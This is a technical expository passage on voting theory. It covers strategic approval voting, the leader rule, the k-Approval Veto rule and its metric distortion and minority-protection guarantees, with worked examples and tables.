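The protocol's guarantee assumes that voters follow the instructions, but some voters can do better by disobeying them. In the five-voter example with κ = 1/2, voter 5 ranks d, b and a in that order and is supposed to approve all three, which makes a the winner with four approvals. If she leaves out a, then a, b and d tie with three approvals each. She prefers b and d to a, so she can only gain from the tie.

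Lying to the poll can work even better. Voter 4 ranks c first, b second and a last. Suppose she tells the poll that b is her favourite, and everybody then follows the protocol. Voter 1 now has to approve candidates down to b to cover three first choices, while voter 5 can stop at b without approving a. Candidate b wins by four approvals to three.

Much of the literature on approval voting assumes that people vote strategically in this way. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which voters act on their beliefs about which candidates are in close contention, and the result confirms those beliefs. *Approval Voting* describes one of their examples.

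| Share of voters | Utility from candidate 1 | Utility from candidate 2 | Utility from candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under plurality, one equilibrium has everyone voting for a favourite and candidate 3 winning with 40% of the vote. Approval voting has no equilibrium in which candidate 3 is the only likely winner, but it has one in which about 40% of voters approve each candidate. In that equilibrium, a third of the first two groups approve both 1 and 2. A voter in the first group who also approves candidate 2 loses one unit of utility if this makes 2 win instead of 1, and gains nine if it makes 2 win instead of 3. She is therefore indifferent if she thinks a close race between 1 and 2 is nine times as likely as one between 2 and 3.

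The poll-based protocol removes the need for such guesses. With κ = 0.382, the first two groups must approve both candidates 1 and 2, because neither candidate alone has enough first choices. The third group approves only candidate 3, who has 40% of first choices. Candidates 1 and 2 therefore tie, each approved by 60% of voters.

Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, makes a more definite prediction by assuming that every approval has a small chance of going unrecorded. A ballot matters only if two candidates are almost tied, and every other candidate is far more likely to be almost tied with the expected winner, or leader, than with anyone else. So a rational voter approves everyone she prefers to the leader and nobody she likes less. She approves the leader only if she prefers the leader to the runner-up. *The Leader Rule* (Laslier, 2009) gives this behaviour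 its name.

The resulting ballots are sincere, and each voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates. In an equilibrium without ties, the leader therefore has approvals from more than half the voters, and every other candidate has approvals from less than half. The voters who approve a rival are those who prefer that rival to the leader, so the leader beats every rival head to head. The supporting share is then at least 1/2 and the ratio at most 3, a better guarantee than the protocol's 4.24.

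Suppose each of the five voters in the first example represents a fifth of a large electorate, and a poll puts a first and b second. Under the leader rule, voters 1 and 2 approve only a, while the other three approve everyone they prefer to a, including b. Candidate b then wins with approval from three-fifths of the electorate, whereas the protocol with κ = 1/2 elected a. But when no candidate beats every rival, Laslier's model has no tie-free equilibrium, because whichever candidate is announced as leader, a majority prefers someone else. The protocol's guarantee still holds in that case.

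Laslier's result also depends on what voters believe about near-ties. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2019), in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, study three-candidate elections in which the number of voters is random and voters' beliefs follow from their strategies. They show that every equilibrium that survives small errors in voters' information violates the assumptions behind the leader rule. In these equilibria, only two candidates are still serious contenders and every voter approves exactly one of them, but a voter's decision to approve the third can depend on how strongly that voter prefers one candidate to another. They also cite an example by Núñez in which approval voting fails to elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

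Strategic voters have good reason to overturn the worst results. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that if the winner's ratio is R, at least a share 1 − 2/(R + 1) of the electorate prefers some other candidate. In the line election, where the ratio is 199, that share is 99%. Even under 2-approval, if a poll showed w ahead, o's voters could spread their second approvals over the other candidates, and o would win easily.

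It is less certain that repeated polls lead there. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) describes an election in which voters adjust their approvals after each poll using a modified version of the leader rule. One candidate beats every rival, but only 3 of the 30 possible poll results lead to that candidate's election. From the others, the polls cycle or settle on someone else. Frank and Peters leave open whether a series of polls starting with their protocol would converge on candidates with low distortion, and how much voters can weaken the protocol's guarantee by departing from it.

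## Combining k-approval scores with vetoes

The rules in the previous section avoid k-approval's bad cases by letting the number of approvals vary. A fixed k can also work if each voter gets k vetoes as well as k approvals. Kizilkaya and Kempe suggested this in 2023 as a compromise between protecting majorities and protecting minorities, and in 2025 they worked out the guarantees of the resulting rule, k-Approval Veto. When k = 1, it is the same as Plurality Veto except in how it handles ties.

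### The procedure

1. Each voter gives one point to each of her k favourite candidates, which makes nk points in all.
2. The voters then cast nk vetoes, k each, one at a time and in any order.
3. A veto goes to the candidate the voter likes least among those still in the race. If that candidate has no points left, the candidate drops out and the veto moves on to her next least favourite. As soon as the veto reaches a candidate with points, it removes one.
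4. Everyone still in the race after the last veto wins.

A candidate who runs out of points stays in until another veto arrives, so several candidates can tie.

Vetoes require more of voters than plain k-approval does. A voter's least favourite remaining candidate depends on who has dropped out, so she must be able to compare all the candidates. Officials must either collect full rankings or ask voters repeatedly as candidates drop out.

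Suppose five voters choose among o, a and b. Voters 1 to 3 rank them o, a, b, and voters 4 and 5 rank them a, b, o.

| | k = 1: o | a | b | k = 2: o | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| After voters 1 to 3 | 2 | out | out | 3 | 1 | out |
| After voters 4 and 5 | 0 | out | out | out | 0 | out |

With k = 1, the majority's favourite, o, wins. With k = 2, o still has only three points, but voters 4 and 5 now have four vetoes between them, and a wins. The order of voting makes no difference in either case.

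In other cases, the order in which voters cast their vetoes can change the winner. In an example from Kizilkaya and Kempe, seven voters rank the candidates a, b, c and five rank them b, a, c. With k = 3, each candidate starts with 12 points, and all 12 voters want to veto c first. If the seven use 12 of their vetoes to remove c's points, they have only nine left for b, while the five have 15 for a, so b wins. If the five remove c's points instead, a wins. Kizilkaya and Kempe observe that moving a veto to the end of the order never hurts the voter who casts it. With simultaneous removal, the same remedy as for Plurality Veto, each voter uses a third of their vetoes on c, which leaves 14 against b and ten against a, so a wins.

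### Why vetoes keep the ratio finite

In the line election with 100 voters and five candidates, 2-approval elects w by 100 approvals to 99, with a ratio of 199. Under 2-Approval Veto, the 99 voters at o also have 198 vetoes between them. They need one to remove x's only point, 100 to remove w's points and one more to eliminate w. The voter in the middle has only two vetoes, too few to remove o's 99 points, so o wins.

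More generally, a voter who prefers o to w never vetoes o while w remains. If w wins, only voters who prefer w to o can have removed o's points, and each of them has k vetoes. So if A voters approve o, at least A/k voters must prefer w to o. In the line election, 50 voters would have to prefer w to o, instead of one.

This observation isn't enough by itself, because few voters may approve o. Kizilkaya and Kempe prove that the distortion is exactly

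2 · min(k + 1, m) − 1.

For 20 candidates this gives the following figures.

| k | Plain k-approval | k-Approval Veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 3 |
| 2 | no finite bound | 5 |
| 5 | no finite bound | 11 |
| 20 | no finite bound | 39 |

Their proof sends flows through a network, but it translates into distances. There are as many vetoes as points, so each veto removes exactly one point. Take a veto that voter i casts against candidate c, and trace the point it removes back to the voter j who gave it. Since w is still in the race, i likes w at least as much as c. What follows depends on j's ballot:

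- If j doesn't approve o, or if c is her favourite, then she likes c at least as much as o. Voter i therefore dominates j in the sense of the previous section, and d(i, w) ≤ d(i, o) + 2d(j, o).
- If j approves o and c isn't her favourite, replace her with some voter v who prefers w to o. The distance from w to o is at most 2d(v, o), so d(i, w) ≤ d(i, o) + 2d(v, o).

Replacements are necessary for (k − 1)A vetoes. At least A/k voters prefer w to o, so if they share the work evenly, each steps in at most k(k − 1) times. Without replacements, no voter appears as j more than k times, once for each point she gave. Nobody's distance to o therefore appears on the right more than k + k(k − 1) = k² times with the factor 2. Adding up the inequalities for all nk vetoes counts every voter i k times, so

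k · SC(w) ≤ k · SC(o) + 2k² · SC(o),

and the ratio is at most 2k + 1. When k = m, all n voters approve o, so at least n/m of them prefer w, and the bound 2/s − 1 gives 2m − 1.

The ratio grows by 2 with each added approval because the same group of dissenters gets more vetoes. Suppose a share t of the voters stand halfway between o and all the other candidates and rank o last, while the rest stand at o. For k below m, o has (1 − t)n points and the dissenters have ktn vetoes, so o drops out if t is greater than 1/(k + 1). With k = 2 and 100 voters, 34 dissenters are enough, and the social cost is 34 for o and 166 for the winner, a ratio of 4.9. An extra approval gives every dissenter another veto but gives o no more points, since o's supporters already approve o. The threshold for t therefore falls from 1/(k + 1) to 1/(k + 2), and the ratio at the threshold, 2/t − 1, rises from 2k + 1 to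 2k + 3.

Such polarising candidates make distortion high when k is large. In *Learning-Augmented Metric Distortion via (p,q)-Veto Core*, Berger, Feldman and colleagues (2023) prove a distortion bound for veto rules with any starting points. For k-Approval Veto the bound is 1 + 2kρ, where ρ is the largest fraction of any candidate's approvals that come from voters who rank that candidate first. In the dissenters' election, all of o's approvals are first choices, so ρ = 1. In the circular election with lists of five, every candidate has one first choice among five approvals, so the bound for k = 5 drops from 11 to 3. With 20 candidates and k = 20, the bound is 5 instead of 39 if no candidate has more than a tenth of the first choices.

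Berger and colleagues apply their theorem to elections in which officials have a guess about which candidate is best. By giving that candidate extra starting points, a veto rule can guarantee a ratio of 2 if the guess is right and 5 if it is wrong. 2-Approval Veto also has a worst case of 5, but in return it protects minorities.

### What a larger k buys

Kizilkaya and Kempe measure this protection by how small a group can keep out the candidates it likes least. A coalition of voters solidly vetoes a set S of candidates if every member ranks all of S below everyone else. The order within S doesn't matter. A rule meets their criterion at level ℓ if no candidate in S can win whenever the coalition's share of the electorate is greater than

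|S|/ℓ,

where |S| is the number of candidates in S. The rule's minority protection is the highest level it always meets.

Level 1 imposes no constraint. Level 2 excludes only a candidate whom more than half the voters rank last. At level m, the highest possible, a group with more than 1/m of the voters can exclude a candidate it ranks last, and a group with more than 2/m can exclude two. No rule can guarantee more, because the voters may split into m equal groups that each rank a different candidate last. If each of these groups could exclude its last choice, no candidate would remain.

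The minority protection of k-Approval Veto is at least k. Each voter gives a candidate at most one point, so the candidates in S start with at most n|S| points between them. A coalition with more than n|S|/k members has more than n|S| vetoes, and all of these go to S until every candidate in S is out. (The Kizilkaya and Kempe conference paper numbers the levels one lower and gives this result as k − 1.)

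For k below m the protection is actually k + 1, because members of the coalition also withhold points from the candidates they rank lowest. A candidate whom a share t of the voters rank last has at most (1 − t)n points and faces ktn vetoes, so t > 1/(k + 1) is enough. For larger sets S, the same count gives a threshold of |S|/(k + |S|) if the coalition's approvals all go to candidates outside S, and |S|/m if some have to go to candidates in S. Neither threshold exceeds |S|/(k + 1).

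In the five-voter election, voters 4 and 5 rank o last. They make up 40% of the electorate, which is less than the half they need to block o when k = 1 but more than the third they need when k = 2. So they can block o when k = 2, even though the other three voters rank o first.

A coalition can also block a candidate w whom its members don't rank last. Let S′ be a set of candidates whom they all prefer to w. While w is in the race, none of their vetoes go to S′, so w must drop out if they have more vetoes than there are points outside S′. In the five-voter election with k = 2, voters 4 and 5 prefer both a and b to o. They have four vetoes, but the candidates other than a and b have only three points in total, so o must drop out. Kizilkaya and Kempe call the set of candidates whom no coalition can block in this way the k-approval veto core. It contains exactly the candidates who can win under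 some order of voting.

When k = m, every candidate starts with n points, and the core is the proportional veto core that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Researchers have applied this core to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel, where avoiding an outcome some group finds intolerable may matter more than pleasing most people.

Plain k-approval protects minorities much less, because a candidate can win with approvals from only k/m of the voters. With 20 candidates, 2-approval can elect someone almost 90% of voters rank last, while 2-Approval Veto never elects anyone more than a third of voters rank last.

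The drawback of this protection is that a majority's favourite may lose. When k is below m, a candidate whom every voter ranks either first or last needs first choices from a share k/(k + 1) of the voters to be safe from losing. This share is half for k = 1, two-thirds for k = 2 and five-sixths for k = 5.

Kizilkaya and Kempe leave open whether another rule could provide the same protection with lower distortion, but the dissenters' election shows that none can. A rule with minority protection ℓ ≥ 2 must reject o whenever more than 1/ℓ of the voters rank o last, even if those voters stand halfway and all the others stand at o. Its ratio in such elections can come arbitrarily close to 2ℓ − 1, which is the distortion of k-Approval Veto with k = ℓ − 1.

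In practice, the protection depends on how united minorities are. With k = 2 and 100 voters, 34 people who all rank o last are guaranteed to prevent o from winning. If a few of them rank someone else last, the guarantee may no longer apply. Kizilkaya and Kempe concede that real minorities rarely agree so perfectly.

### Judging candidates by the median or worst-off voter

Another way to protect minorities is to change the definition of social cost. Anshelevich and colleagues order the voters from nearest to farthest from a candidate and use one voter's distance instead of the total. For α between 0 and 1, the α-percentile cost is the distance of voter number αn + 1 (rounded down). With 100 voters, the median cost (α = 1/2) is the distance of the 51st voter, and the cost for α = 0.9 is the distance of the 91st. The egalitarian cost is the distance of the farthest voter. The definition of distortion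 is otherwise the same.

The voters in the supporting share s prefer w to o, so each is at least D/2 from o, where D is the distance between the two candidates. If α is at least 1 − s, the α-percentile cost of o is therefore at least D/2. The cost of w is at most D higher, so the ratio of w's cost to o's is at most 3.

Under plurality, s is at least 1/m, so the ratio is at most 3 when α is at least (m − 1)/m. With 20 candidates, the bound holds for the 95th percentile and above. For lower α, the ratio has no upper bound, as the vote-splitting election shows.

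Plain k-approval with k from 2 to m − 1 has no finite guarantee at any fixed percentile. In the line election with 100 voters, the ratio is infinite for every α below 0.99, and this threshold can be brought arbitrarily close to 1 by adding voters. So k-approval, like plurality, has no finite guarantee for the median, and plurality does better only for α near 1.

k-Approval Veto has a distortion of at most 5 for every α of at least k/(k + 1). If D is at most four-fifths of w's cost, then o's cost is at least the remaining fifth, and the bound follows immediately. Otherwise w's cost is below 5D/4, and it is enough to show that o's cost is at least D/4.

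Suppose it isn't. Then more than k/(k + 1) of the voters are within D/4 of o. Each of them is less than 3D/4 from every other nearby voter's favourite, by way of o, and more than 3D/4 from w, so they never veto one another's favourites while w is in the race. Those favourites have more than nk/(k + 1) points from first choices alone. The remaining voters, fewer than n/(k + 1) of them, don't have enough vetoes to remove all those points, so w can't win.

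For α below k/(k + 1), the distortion can be infinite when k is below m. The five-voter election shows this for k = 2 and the median. Voters 1 to 3 are at o, and voters 4 and 5 are at distance 1 from them, at the same point as a and b. The median voter is at distance 0 from o but 1 from the winner, a, so the ratio of median distances is infinite. The total distance is 2 for o and 3 for a, a ratio of 1.5.

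| Rule, with 20 candidates | Percentiles with a finite guarantee | Guarantee at those percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 95th and above | 3 |
| k-approval, k from 2 to 19 | none | none |
| k-Approval Veto, k = 1 | 50th and above | 5 |
| k-Approval Veto, k = 2 | 67th and above | 5 |
| k-Approval Veto, k = 5 | 83rd and above | 5 |
| k-Approval Veto, k = 20 | 95th and above | 3 |

The last row has a 3 because at least a twentieth of the voters must prefer the winner to o when k = 20, as under plurality.

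An election with three voters shows why no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 5 for the median.

| Voter | Ranking | Distance to w | Distance to y | Distance to o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w, y, o | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | y, o, w | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | o, w, y | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Median | | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The rankings form a cycle, so we can take w to be whichever candidate wins. Kizilkaya and Kempe use longer cycles to extend the bound to every α from 1/2 up to 1. Their examples need more candidates as α rises, so plurality can still guarantee a distortion of 3 at the highest percentiles when m is fixed. Below the median, every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion.

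Almost any sensible rule guarantees a distortion of at most 3 when cost is the worst-off voter's distance from the winner. If one voter prefers w to o, she is at least D/2 from o, and the argument from the supporting share applies. The guarantee holds for plurality, and for plain k-approval if the tie-break never elects a Pareto-dominated candidate. No deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3. Suppose two voters disagree about two candidates, w and o, and w wins. If o is at 0, w at 2, w's supporter at 1 and o's supporter at −1, the farthest voter is at distance 1 from o and 3 from w.

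k-Approval Veto needs one more step, because for k below m it can elect a Pareto-dominated candidate. That happens only if the dominating candidate has no approvals. Suppose o dominates w, and let i be the voter farthest from w. She vetoed some candidate c whom she likes no better than w, so c's egalitarian cost is at least as high as w's. But c had a point to lose and o had none, so somebody prefers c to o. The cost of c, and therefore of w, is at most three times that of o.

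The egalitarian guarantee is thus 3 for every k, and the percentile guarantee covers fewer percentiles as k grows. Neither measure gives a reason to choose k above 1, although minority protection rises with k. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this mismatch as an open problem. It arises partly because rankings don't record how strongly a minority objects to a candidate. In the five-voter election, if voters 4 and 5 stand at a, blocking o puts each of them one unit closer to the winner and each of the other three voters one unit farther away. If voters 4 and 5 instead stand halfway between o and a, and the two candidates are two units apart, blocking o leaves their distance to the winner unchanged and puts each of the others two units farther away.
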